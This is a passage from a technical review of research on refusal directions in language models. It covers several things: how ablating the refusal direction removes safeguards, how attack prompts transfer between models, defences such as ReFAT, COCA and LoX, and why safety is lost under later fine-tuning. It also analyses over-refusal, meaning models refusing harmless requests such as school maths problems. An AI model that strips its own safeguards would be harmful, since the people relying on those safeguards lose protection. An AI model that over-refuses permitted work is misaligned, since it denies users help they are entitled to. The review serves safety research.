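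| Ordinary refusal training | 17%, 51% | 42%, 70% | 26%, 44% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 9%, 37% | 27%, 67% | 12%, 64% |
| ReFAT | 8%, 10% | 18%, 21% | 9%, 19% |

ReFAT's other drawbacks were small. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.7 points for Llama and Mistral and rose by 0.4 for Gemma. Mistral answered 88% of harmless requests that look risky, down from 92%, but ordinary refusal training caused the same drop. ReFAT needed about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary training, while continuous adversarial training needed 11 times as many forward and backward passes.

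The models became more robust because the training stopped them from relying on the one signal they would otherwise have used, which supports the argument that depending on a single direction is a weakness. Yu and colleagues did not measure what replaced the old signal. It may occupy several directions, or it may lie along a single new one that a difference in means doesn't detect.

Some text attacks still succeeded against the trained Llama model, often when they drew it into another language or an unfamiliar style of English. Yu and colleagues think this happened because they computed the refusal direction from a narrow set of plain English instructions. If so, a direction that works well on ordinary requests may miss part of the refusal signal in other languages and styles.

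Other kinds of adversarial training can concentrate the signal. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They computed the differences in activations between paired harmful and harmless requests, and measured what share of the variation in those differences lay along the two strongest directions. They then removed each model's own refusal direction and counted the remaining refusals.

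| Version of Llama-2-7B | Share along the two strongest directions | Refusals left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Training that disturbs the input vectors | 49% | 38% |
| Original chat model | 54% | 20% |
| Training that disturbs activations in an early layer (latent adversarial training) | 74% | 17% |

Models with a more concentrated signal refused less often under attack, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and the gap between 20% and 17% is within the margin of error. Abbas and colleagues also do not appear to have subtracted the average difference before calculating the shares, so the centring problem applies here too.

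Concentration also had an advantage, because directions computed from the other two models were somewhat less effective against the model with the most concentrated signal. An attacker therefore needed that model's own activations to do the most damage. But in Labunets's experiments, varying the refusal openers made removal less effective, which is further evidence that concentration makes refusal easier to remove.

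### Reducing the dimensions of the whole model

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) attribute the weakness to the number of dimensions in a model's activations rather than to the shape of its refusal signal. They argue that having more dimensions lets a model represent abstract ideas, including safety, along straight lines, which attackers can then exploit.

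Part of Teo and colleagues' evidence comes from probes that separate descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant events. They used emotion rather than refusal because the smallest models they wanted to compare have no safety-trained versions. The probes were more accurate in models whose activations have over 2,000 dimensions. However, those models also tend to have more parameters and more training, so the number of dimensions may not be the cause. Refusal directions also work in smaller models, such as the 1,536-dimension Qwen2.5 model that Wollschläger and colleagues tested.

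The theoretical part uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. For linear classifiers with weight vectors no longer than $L$, trained on $N$ examples with $D$ dimensions, Teo and colleagues show that under their assumptions

$$\mathfrak{R}_N \;\lesssim\; L\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}} .$$

Halving the number of dimensions lowers this limit by about 29%. Teo and colleagues conclude that an effective direction should be harder to find in a smaller space. The formula doesn't establish this, because it limits how well a classifier can fit noise, while harmful and harmless requests differ systematically. In learning theory, a lower limit usually means that a classifier fitted to a sample will work better on new examples, which would help the attacker.

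The experiments are more informative. Teo and colleagues tried two ways of reducing dimensions in three chat models. One applies a random projection inside one attention head of each layer. The other inserts a bottleneck near the start of the model, which compresses each activation into half as many numbers and then expands it again. Both involve fine-tuning. The attack moves activations along the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused, and the figures in brackets are for the same fine-tuning without compression.

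| Model | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | Random projection, attacked | Bottleneck, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 97% | 3% | 94% (66%) | 95% (55%) |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 92% | 41% | 90% (37%) | 82% (0%) |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 99% | 11% | 89% (14%) | 23% (8%) |

Random projection restored most refusals in all three models, and the bracketed results show that fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the gain. The bottleneck worked in Llama and Gemma but hardly at all in Qwen.

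Attackers can also use the direction in reverse, to make a model refuse harmless requests. Both defences reduced this effect but did not stop it. Under this attack, the original Llama model refused 100% of harmless requests, compared with 63% for the version with random projection and 30% for the version with the bottleneck.

Random projection also damaged the Llama model's other abilities. The model did well on text similar to its fine-tuning data but failed many tasks involving database queries, dialogue summaries and school mathematics. With the bottleneck, Llama scored close to its original level on several such tests.

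These defences compress everything the model represents, so they don't show that a compact refusal signal is safer. Plots of the Llama activations suggest nearly the opposite, because harmful and harmless requests no longer formed two cleanly separated groups after compression. Teo and colleagues suggest that the model may now encode safety nonlinearly. The attack failed because there was no longer one clear direction to exploit, but an attacker who searched for one by optimisation, as Wollschläger and colleagues did, might still find one that works.

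### Naming the harm before refusing

*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the best case for concentrating the refusal signal. Its method, concept concentration (COCA), rewrites the training replies to harmful requests so that the model learns to reason about the request, name the harmful concepts in it, and check whether any are unsafe before refusing.

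Yang and colleagues start from a proof that if information about harm is entangled with other useful information in a general, nonlinear way, no edit to an activation can remove all the information about harm without also removing everything else useful. They propose making the boundary between harmful and harmless requests simpler. For a simplified model that learns to name the concept and choose the reply together, they prove that information about harm ends up along a single direction. They acknowledge that a real language model doesn't have the separate parts this proof assumes.

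COCA was tested with two fine-tuning methods, LoFiT and ReFT, which make small learned changes to a model's internal representations. The figures below are average success rates over six kinds of text attack.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| LoFiT, ordinary refusals | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| LoFiT, replies with reasoning but without COCA's format | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| LoFiT, COCA | 10.4% | 16.9% |
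| ReFT, ordinary refusals | 44.3% | 39.5% |
| ReFT, COCA | 22.4% | 20.6% |

The gain came without a loss of general ability. Under LoFiT, the Llama model averaged 43.6% on five math and coding tests with ordinary refusals and 44.3% with COCA. In Qwen, mistaken refusals of harmless requests fell from 33% to 21%.

Most of the improvement seems to come from reasoning before the reply, since reasoning without COCA's format already cut the rate to 17% in Llama and 19% in Qwen. That leaves less for concentration to explain, especially in Qwen. The evidence that the signal became more concentrated is also weak. It is mainly a two-dimensional plot of activations at one layer of Llama, in which harmful and harmless requests separate more cleanly and disguised requests lie closer to plain ones. Yang and colleagues don't report how many dimensions the signal occupies.

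One of their control experiments counts against uniformity as the explanation. They replaced the specific concepts in the training replies with the same generic phrase about violating ethical guidelines for every harmful request. Every kind of attack became more successful, by 35 percentage points or more in the worst case. If making harmful requests look alike were what protects the model, this version should have worked at least as well as the original. A clear boundary may help, but the model seems to need specific information about the harm to place requests on the correct side of it.

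Deliberate compression would go further and train the activations of every hazardous request towards a fixed target. Circuit breaking is similar, but it sends hazardous activations to random subspaces instead of a single point. In the 2025 comparison by Yang and colleagues, it held average attack success to 7.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and 6.6% in Qwen-2.5-7B, lower than COCA with either LoFiT or ReFT. It also preserved scores in mathematics and coding. But attacks could make the models produce random, repetitive or meaningless text instead of a refusal, and one kind of attack still succeeded 40% of the time in Llama and 32% in Qwen. These results show that disrupting hazardous activations can block harmful answers, but they leave open whether gathering them at one point would do the same.

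### Editing a model and writing to it

People who use a model through a website or an API can usually change only its input, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also change its activations and weights. A model that resists attacks from one group may not resist attacks from the other. In Gemma-7B, continuous adversarial training lowered the average success rate of text attacks from 26% to 12% compared with ordinary refusal training, but it raised the success rate of removing the refusal direction from 44% to 64%.

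Relying on one direction for refusal clearly makes a model easier to attack if the attacker can edit it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that, in 12 models with one billion parameters each, removing each model's own refusal direction raised the average share of plainly harmful requests that it failed to refuse from 26% to 94%. Removing a random direction, tested in three of the models, changed the share by at most 2.5 percentage points. How tightly the requests cluster matters little for this attack, because it removes the whole signal. Spreading refusal over more directions would make the attack harder, but someone who has the weights could still look for the other directions or retrain the model.

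Such an attacker also needs access to the target model. When the researchers took a refusal direction from one model and removed it from another that had been pretrained separately, the second model's refusals hardly changed, even though both models had the same architecture and training data. The two models' refusal directions were almost at right angles. The first model's direction worked well on the second only after a conversion that required activations from both.

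Prompts carry over much more easily. When the researchers took the tenth of disguised requests that most often got past one model and tried them on a model from another pretraining run on the same data, the requests got through only about 7% less often. Keeping a model's weights private therefore protects it against the removal of its refusal direction, but protects it less against prompts developed on a similar open model.

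The refusal direction also only partly explains which prompts a model refuses. In another experiment with these small models, the researchers gave each prompt the relative position along the refusal direction that it had in a model from a different pretraining run. This made the edited model's refusals more like the other model's. Refusals are normally more similar between two copies with the same pretraining than between two separately pretrained models, and the edit closed about 48% of that gap. The rest must come from something else, such as other directions or other layers.

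In the margin example, the success of attackers who can only write prompts depends on how the requests' margins are distributed and how far text can move the activations. The defences tested so far change both at once, along with the number of directions that refusal depends on. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with the same average margin but different spreads, then run the same text attacks on each. If the example is right, copies with tightly clustered margins should resist more of the weak attacks and fewer of the strong ones.

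## Does compression make models refuse harmless requests?

A model can also fail by refusing harmless requests, such as how to blow up a balloon. Repetitive refusals in the training data seem to cause this over-refusal, because changing only how the refusals are written changes how often it happens. There is much less evidence that compressed activations are the reason. The best-known paper to argue for that link prints a formula that would increase compression, yet reports that training with it made over-refusal less common.

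Most of the studies below measure over-refusal with XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions worded like harmful ones.

### How repetitive are refusals?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that repetitive safety data compresses a model's activations into a few directions, and that this leads the model to refuse harmless requests.

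They first measured how repetitive the data is by dividing the number of different two-word sequences in a set of replies by the total number. The result was 0.048 for WildJailbreak, a large safety dataset, and 0.205 for general instruction data.

The figure of 0.048 is the lowest of the three safety datasets. The other two scored 0.103 and 0.152, so the average is about 0.10, half the figure for general data. The general sample also seems to be partly in Spanish, since its most common three-word sequences include "sin embargo" and "por ejemplo" with their punctuation. A second language adds many word pairs that no English refusal could contain. Refusals are clearly more repetitive than ordinary replies, but the fourfold gap exaggerates the difference.

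The gradient explanation of repeated refusals depends on the first token, but this measure covers the whole reply, so it doesn't show how varied the openings are.

### A score for rotation

Liu and colleagues then trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples each, of which between 0% and 100% were safety data. For each copy, they collected the activations at the last token of each prompt in a set, pooled them across all layers into one cloud of points, and found the cloud's principal directions. Their alignment score is the cosine between a copy's third principal direction and that of the copy trained without safety data. They chose the third because they estimated that the cloud has about three dimensions.

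| Share of safety data | Alignment score | Equivalent angle | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0° | 63% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 24° | 79% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 32° | 84% |
| 60% | 0.84 | 33° | 82% |
| 80% | 0.77 | 40° | 85% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 41° | 97% |

Across all 11 copies, the score and the false refusal rate have a correlation of about −0.94. But both depend on the share of safety data, so we would expect them to be correlated even if neither affected the other. A model trained only on safety data also refuses nearly everything, which is unsurprising.

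The score measures how far one direction has rotated, so it can miss a collapse. Suppose a cloud has variances of 9, 4 and 1 along its three main directions. If the first grows to 900, its share of the variance rises from 64% to over 99%, but the third direction hasn't moved, so the score is still 1. The score can also fall without a collapse. If the third and fourth variances are 1.05 and 1.00, and training raises the fourth to 1.10, the two directions swap ranks and the score drops from 1 to 0, even though the cloud has hardly changed shape.

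The paper states that variance became more concentrated as the share of safety data grew, but its table gives only the alignment score. Pooling the layers is also a problem because activations in the paper's example grow about a hundredfold in length from the first layer to the last, so their squared lengths grow about ten-thousandfold. The late layers therefore largely determine the principal directions, which may mostly reflect how activations change with depth rather than how requests differ.

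The rotation may still be real. In a separate comparison with a common set of directions, the model trained only on safety data scored 0.84, while models trained on other single subjects scored above 0.98. Safety data therefore seems to change this geometry more than other single-subject data does.

The upward trend in false refusals is more believable than the absolute rates. The copy trained without any safety data refused 63% of harmless prompts, although base models rarely refuse and nothing in its training data should have taught it to. The paper's main baseline appears to have refused only about half of the XSTest prompts, even though at least a tenth of its training mixture was safety data.

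### The sign of the loss

To test whether compression causes false refusals, we would need to change the compression and see whether the refusals change. Liu and colleagues tried this by adding a term to the training objective, which they call Variance Concentration Loss. The abstract states that it "penalizes excessive variance concentration". Written in terms of variances, the printed formula is

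$$\text{added loss} = -\,\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d},$$

where $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the variances of activations from the middle layers along their principal directions. The fraction is the share of variance along the top $k$ of these directions.

Training minimises the loss, which is minus the share of variance in the top directions. The loss is −0.5 if that share is 50% and −0.9 if it is 90%, so training pushes variance into the top directions, which is the opposite of what the abstract describes.

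The minus sign is probably not just a typing error, because it matches the main text, where the loss "encourages variance to concentrate along a small number of principal directions". The pressure to concentrate variance would also be strong. At the best-performing weight, 50, raising the top directions' share of the variance from 50% to 90% would lower the total loss by 20, while the ordinary loss per token in this kind of training is usually around 1.

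The results improved a great deal with the added loss:

| Model and training | Harmless XSTest prompts handled correctly | HarmBench safety score | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | 51% | 74% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, added loss | 86% | 84% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 56% | 78% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, added loss | 89% | 86% | 65% |

If the experiments used the printed formula, concentrating the activations reduced false refusals by 35 percentage points in the smaller model and 33 in the larger one and made both models safer, which counts against the paper's main claim. If the code used a plus sign instead, spreading the activations out produced these gains, and the results support the claim. The paper doesn't report how concentrated the activations were after training, which would show whether the code used the printed formula.

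Even with the printed sign, the results would not show that a compact refusal signal helps. The loss applies to harmless and harmful examples together, and the easiest way to concentrate their combined variance may be to move the two groups further apart. In the earlier example of a shifted cloud, harmful requests lie 10 units from the harmless mean, with a variance of 0.25 in each of 100 dimensions. Suppose there are equally many harmless requests with the same scatter. The gap between the groups then contributes a variance of 25 along the shared direction, and scatter contributes another 25 across all dimensions. The top direction holds 25.25/50, or about half, of the variance. Doubling the gap raises that share to about 80% without making either group tighter. A model with better-separated groups should refuse fewer harmless requests and answer fewer harmful ones.

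An appendix to the paper reports that the activations for harmful prompts spread further apart in deeper layers and suggests that safety training may cause this, which is hard to reconcile with collapse. But activations of every kind grow longer with depth, so the spread would probably grow without safety training too.

### From refusing everything to answering attacks

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked over-refusal and refusal geometry through a single training run in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with R2D2, a defence that keeps a pool of attack prompts, updates them against the current model, and trains the model to answer them with a fixed refusal. They also trained the model on general conversations during the run.

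The table shows how often attacks succeeded when they were prepared in advance as one set and when they were regenerated against each version of the model. For the last column, three people rated the answers to 60 harmless everyday prompts.

| Training step | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Success of fixed attacks | Success of regenerated attacks | Answers at least partly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
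| 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 66% | 4% | 42% | 63% |
| 500 | 23% | 25% | 61% | 87% |

At step 50, the model seemed perfectly secure, but it refused every safe test prompt and gave no helpful answers. As it began answering harmless prompts again, attacks also began to succeed. The same trade-off appears when researchers add refusal directions to a finished model, but here it occurred during training. The regenerated attacks in the table are the stronger of two kinds; the weaker kind succeeded 27% of the time at step 500.

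A second copy, trained only on the general conversations, refused 8% of safe prompts at step 500, and the fixed attacks succeeded against it 58% of the time. R2D2 therefore made the model harder to attack with fixed prompts, but also more likely to refuse safe ones.

### An effective rank of 1.24

Lan and colleagues also tracked effective rank, using the entropy definition. It stayed near 1.24 throughout R2D2 training, even as over-refusal fell from 100% to 23%. This rank does not measure how many dimensions harmful requests occupied, so a value near 1.24 does not show that they occupied little more than one.

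They subtracted the mean activation of harmless requests from that of harmful ones at each of five token positions and each candidate layer. The differences form the rows of a matrix, and the effective rank is the rank of that matrix. A low value means that the differences mostly point the same way across positions and layers.

Taking a difference in means removes the scatter before the calculation begins, so the shifted cloud would add the same row to the matrix even if all its harmful requests sat at their average position.

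Long rows also affect the effective rank more than short ones. Two perpendicular differences have an effective rank of only 1.18 if one is five times as long as the other. Since activations usually grow with depth, a few late layers could keep the rank low even if the direction changed a lot in earlier layers. The rank was also about the same, between 1.23 and 1.27, in the copy trained only on general conversations, so a low rank is not a sign of refusal training.

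The flat rank rules out the explanation that adversarial training produced the early robustness by adding dimensions to the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. It doesn't show whether refused requests bunched together, whether harmless lookalikes moved into the same region, or whether the model gained refusal directions that a difference in means can't detect. Wollschläger and colleagues found such directions in other models.

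Rotation does not explain the results either. By step 500, the main directions in the matrix had rotated by up to 43° under R2D2 and up to 53° in the other copy, each measured from an early checkpoint, yet the other copy refused far fewer safe prompts. This is a reason not to treat rotation as a cause of over-refusal, but it does not refute Liu and colleagues' result, because they measured rotation in a different set of directions.

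The layer containing the most useful direction did change. Lan and colleagues looked for directions that separate refusing from complying and that can be removed with barely any effect on the model's predictions on safe prompts. The best one was in layer 23 or 24 until step 100, and in layer 0 at steps 250 and 500.

Removing directions at the later checkpoints increased refusals, whereas removing the refusal direction in Arditi and colleagues' models stopped them. Removing three directions from layer 0 at step 500 raised refusals of safe prompts from 23% to 97%, and the fixed attacks stopped working. The share of everyday prompts that got an at least partly helpful answer fell from 87% to 38%.

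Lan and colleagues conclude that a few directions control refusal but this control is tied to helpfulness. Another possibility is that the model needs those directions to recognise a harmless request and refuses when it can't. If so, losing information about requests can directly cause over-refusal, the kind of harm people worry compression will cause. But removing directions from the first layer disturbs every later layer, and the experiment covers only one model and one training run per method.

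### Where mistaken refusals lie

If models refuse harmless requests because those requests fall into a compact cluster of harmful ones, the wrongly refused requests should lie close to the correctly refused ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* examined this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using harmless tasks on alarming text, such as translating a sentence about violence or judging its sentiment.

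In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task. Refused translation requests lay among the answered ones, a short distance from their average, rather than among refused harmful requests. The direction from answered to refused requests also varied by task. This suggests that the model still represented the requested task even when it refused.

The paper then asked how well one direction could summarise the refusal directions from different tasks.

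| Model | Share captured for mistaken refusals | Share captured for refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 67% | 74% |

Mistaken refusals therefore seem to involve more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests, but the gap is large only in Llama. The paper calls the evidence from the other two models weaker.

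Noise could account for some of the gap. The shifts for mistaken refusals are small, and most tasks in the Llama experiment provided fewer than 20 examples. Suppose every task had the same direction, so that the true number of dimensions was one for both harmful requests and mistaken refusals. Suppose also that the shift was 10 units for harmful requests and 3 for mistaken refusals. If each average came from 20 requests with a variance of 0.25 in each of 100 dimensions, sampling noise would add about 2.5 to the squared length of each difference. The shared direction would then capture about 98% of the total for harmful requests (100/102.5) but only 78% for mistaken refusals (9/11.5).

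Interventions in Llama provide better evidence that the two kinds of refusal differ. Removing the direction for harmful requests lowered correct refusals from 65% to 20% and mistaken ones from 55% to 25%, so the two kinds share a component. But an adjustment tailored to each task eliminated mistaken refusals and lowered correct ones only to 30%.

The results also depend on which refusals count as mistakes. The paper counts any refusal of a harmless task as over-refusal, even when the task is to translate a question about how to make a poisonous gas. Some developers might want a model to refuse that translation. XSTest, by contrast, mostly covers innocent requests whose wording sounds dangerous.

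A wrongly refused request can lie far from harmful requests at one point in the model and close to them at another. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that wrongly refused requests lay nearer to other refused requests at the decision token. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) plotted harmful requests and harmless lookalikes at several depths in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The two groups were distinct at layer 13 and increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. A two-dimensional plot can hide separation in other dimensions, so this is weak evidence that the groups merge. Still, both results fit a model that represents the requests differently and then gives them the same answer.

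### Changing only the refusals

Experiments that change the training data give clearer evidence about causes. *Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the structure of the replies. The table shows how many harmless XSTest prompts each model answered afterwards.

| Replies to harmful requests in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
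|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then an explanation | 39% | 49% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 56% |
| Explanation, then a stock refusal | 60% | 60% |
| Explanation alone | 71% | 75% |
| Explanation alone, in generic terms | 66% | 69% |
| Explanation alone, naming the requested action | 80% | 83% |

The models answered at most 8% of harmful requests under any of these conditions, compared with at most 2% when a stock refusal came first. Dropping the stock refusal therefore made the models slightly less safe but much less likely to refuse harmless requests.

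The effect of the stock refusal's position fits the first-token account. Moving the refusal from the start of the reply to the end hardly changes how repetitive the replies are overall, but it raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered from 39% to 60%. Putting it in the middle of the explanation raised the share to 58%.

But repetition can't explain the whole pattern. A stock refusal with no explanation is the most repetitive reply in the table, yet it led to fewer mistakes than the same refusal followed by an explanation. Explanations that named the requested action worked better than generic ones in both models, perhaps because they tie the refusal to the harmful part of the request.

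### Changing only the harmless examples

Xue and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the wording of harmful training prompts. These prompts usually contain innocent parts, such as "can you help me" or a mention of making a video. When training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, the model may also learn to refuse harmless requests that contain those parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

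In one test, GPT-4o rewrote harmful training prompts to remove the harm but keep everything else. A version of Llama-3-8B that rarely refused requests initially refused 4% of these rewrites. After fine-tuning on only harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them. When the fine-tuning data also included ordinary harmless examples, it refused 71% of the same rewrites, but only 45% of looser rewrites that dropped more of the original details. The model's mistaken refusals therefore depended partly on how closely a harmless prompt resembled its harmful training data.

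The next experiment is the most useful for judging compression. Xue and colleagues kept the same harmful prompts and refusals but changed the harmless examples. They trained one copy of the model with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca and the other with 248 harmless prompts made from the refusal triggers.

| Test | General harmless examples | Matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of hard harmless lookalikes | 99.9% | 59% |
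| Refusals of ordinary user questions | 57% | 21% |
| Refusals of school maths problems | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 1% | 8% |

The copy trained on general examples refused nearly every school maths problem. Both copies were trained on equally repetitive refusals, so repetitive refusals alone are not enough to cause over-refusal this severe. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so the rates are approximate, but counting errors are unlikely to explain such large differences.

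The two explanations are compatible. If every harmful prompt gets the same refusal, the model can't learn from the reply which part of the prompt was the problem, so it can rely on any cue the harmful prompts share. A refusal that names the harm helps the model identify the right cue, and matched harmless examples show which cues to ignore. Neither remedy requires changing how many dimensions the activations occupy.

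### A concentrated training signal

Training on repeated refusals could also cause over-refusal through the gradients that update the weights. Chen and colleagues found that harmful training examples produce similar gradients, so their effects add up along a few directions. They then worked out how a training step on harmful examples affects a harmless request that resembles them.

Let $m$ be the log probability of a refusal minus the log probability of a helpful reply to the lookalike. Let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients that training on each of those replies would produce, and let $\bar g$ be the average gradient from harmful examples. A small step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples then changes $m$ by approximately

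$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}})^\top \bar g .$$

If the harmful gradient is more similar to the gradient for refusing the lookalike than to the one for helping with it, the step makes the model more likely to refuse it. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful gradient was more similar to the one for refusing. A model can therefore learn to refuse harmless requests even if every label in its training data is correct.

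Chen and colleagues' remedy removes from the gradients of harmless lookalikes anything along the ten main directions of the harmful gradients. It also adds a loss that pushes the activations of harmful requests and lookalikes apart. All the trained versions below used the same 500 examples, including 100 lookalikes with helpful replies. The figures show how many hard lookalikes each model answered.

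| Training | Gemma-7B-it | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 26% | 20% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58% | 66% | 59% |
| Gradient change only | 66% | 72% | 70% |
| Separation loss only | 64% | 69% | 66% |
| Both | 70% | 77% | 73% |

In the Llama models, most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning on data that included lookalikes. Changing the gradients added 6 to 11 percentage points across the three models, which is the best evidence that the concentrated training signal plays some part in over-refusal. However, the method leaves the harmful gradients as concentrated as before and changes only how they affect the lookalikes. Chen and colleagues also say their analysis doesn't show that the concentrated signal is the only cause.

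A concentrated weight change can leave the existing variation in the activations intact, so this experiment supports a link between repeated refusals and over-refusal that doesn't depend on the activations collapsing.

### Tight clusters and misplaced clusters

The threshold model used earlier for attacks also helps distinguish compression from displacement. Suppose the positions of harmless lookalikes follow a bell curve whose average is 2 units below the refusal threshold. If training moves all of them 3 units towards refusal, their average ends up 1 unit above the threshold.

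| Average position of the lookalikes | Refused, spread of 0.5 | Refused, spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units below the threshold | almost none | 16% |
| 1 unit above the threshold | 98% | 69% |

Compressing the cluster of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones reduces over-refusal if the cluster's centre is on the correct side of the refusal boundary, and increases it otherwise. The cluster's position therefore matters more than its tightness, and training on repeated refusals can shift it toward refusal unless the harmless training data prevents this.

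Repeated refusals produce a large shared shift in activations, which lowers the uncentred measures of rank. The same shift can push harmless requests that resemble harmful ones over the threshold for refusal. This would explain why over-refusal can appear alongside compression without being caused by it. A training method that better separated harmful requests from harmless lookalikes could then reduce over-refusal while making the activations more concentrated. The printed version of Liu and colleagues' loss may have done this.

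The studies so far support repetitive refusals and poorly matched harmless examples as causes of over-refusal. They don't show that compressed activations also contribute. One test would be to train copies of a model on identical data, some with a positive sign on that loss and others with a negative sign, applying it separately to harmful requests and to harmless lookalikes. If over-refusal changed while the average activations of both groups stayed the same, compression itself would be responsible.

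## Is refusal lost in later fine-tuning because it occupies few dimensions?

Developers often fine-tune a chat model for a new purpose, such as solving maths problems, after it has learned to refuse harmful requests. The model can then start answering requests it used to refuse, even if the new data contains nothing harmful. There is fairly good evidence that a low-rank change to the weights is enough to produce refusal, but little evidence for the popular explanation that the low rank makes refusal easy for later training to overwrite.

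In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two chat models on just 100 ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 6% to 75% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7% to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell from 69% to 55% for Llama and from 74% to 70% for Qwen. Guo, Chen and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama.

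The damage was much smaller with LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains small low-rank additions to them. After 100 examples, Llama still refused nearly all harmful requests and had lost almost no general knowledge. After 5,000 examples, it answered 45% of harmful requests, while its knowledge score was still 65%. Refusal therefore seems to weaken before other abilities, but it collapsed most sharply in a model that the training had damaged more broadly.

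Wei, Huang and colleagues gave an early version of the low-rank explanation in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They found that modifying a specific 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while modifying a random 3% had almost no effect, according to the summary in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Someone who searches for the critical weights can therefore find them, but this doesn't explain why training on maths problems would happen to change them.

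### A few directions in every weight matrix

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, measured how much of the safety change a model needs. They took base versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and trained them to refuse with preference optimisation, using between 22,500 and 65,600 examples. For each weight matrix, they computed the change $\Delta W$, ranked its directions by size, and added only the top $k$ back to the base model:

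$$W_{\text{base}} + \mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W).$$

Three directions per matrix were enough to restore refusal in most of the models, but the Llama model with the most safety training needed six. Perin and colleagues call the number of directions needed the effective rank, though it measures an effect on behaviour rather than how a matrix's size is spread over its directions.

The count of three to six directions applies to each matrix. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with seven large matrices each, so six directions per matrix amount to 1,344 rank-one edits. These directions are enough for refusal, but they don't make up most of the change, which is spread over many directions. In the Llama models, even the top ten directions accounted for only 39% to 47% of the length of $\Delta W$, or about 15% to 22% of its squared length.

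Perin and colleagues tested whether later training overwrites this part by fine-tuning the models on maths problems and measuring the total change from the base model. In the Llama model with the least safety training, the share of that change's length along the top ten safety directions fell from 0.43 to 0.17. In the Llama model with the most, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22, and that model kept more of its refusals than the other did.

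Either erasure or dilution of the safety change could produce these numbers. Suppose the safety change has length 1, with 0.4 of that length along the top directions. If maths training adds a change of length 2 at right angles to both the safety change and those directions, the share falls to $0.4/\sqrt{1+4}$, or 0.18, even though the safety change is intact. A larger safety change would also be harder to dilute, which could explain why the model with more safety training did better.

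Strengthening the top directions gives more direct evidence. LoX, which stands for low-rank extrapolation, changes the weights once, before any further fine-tuning:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W).$$

The usual setting, $\alpha = 1.25$, makes the top directions 2.25 times as strong. The table shows how many harmful requests each model answered after further training on harmless data, first without LoX and then with it.

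| Model and number of safety examples | After maths problems | After general instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 22,500 | 47%, 13% | 69%, 56% |
| Llama-2-7B, 65,600 | 11%, 0% | 32%, 9% |
| Mistral-7B, 22,500 | 12%, 10% | 80%, 77% |
| Mistral-7B, 65,600 | 22%, 10% | 69%, 66% |

LoX helped the Llama models a lot, but it hardly protected Mistral against training on general instructions. Under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, the Llama model with less safety training answered 81% of harmful requests with LoX and 69% without it. The baseline figures are also uncertain, since the paper gives 33%, 47% and 53% in different places for the same Llama model after maths training.

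These results count against the idea that low rank causes the fragility, because LoX makes the safety change more concentrated, yet refusal lasted longer. If the strengthened directions began with 15% of the change's squared size, multiplying them by 2.25 would raise their share to 47%. In the threshold model, LoX increases the margin, so the same later training is less likely to push a request below the threshold. LoX also reduced the helpfulness of the Llama model with the most safety training from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale of 1 to 5, before any later training.

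### Low-rank but not separate

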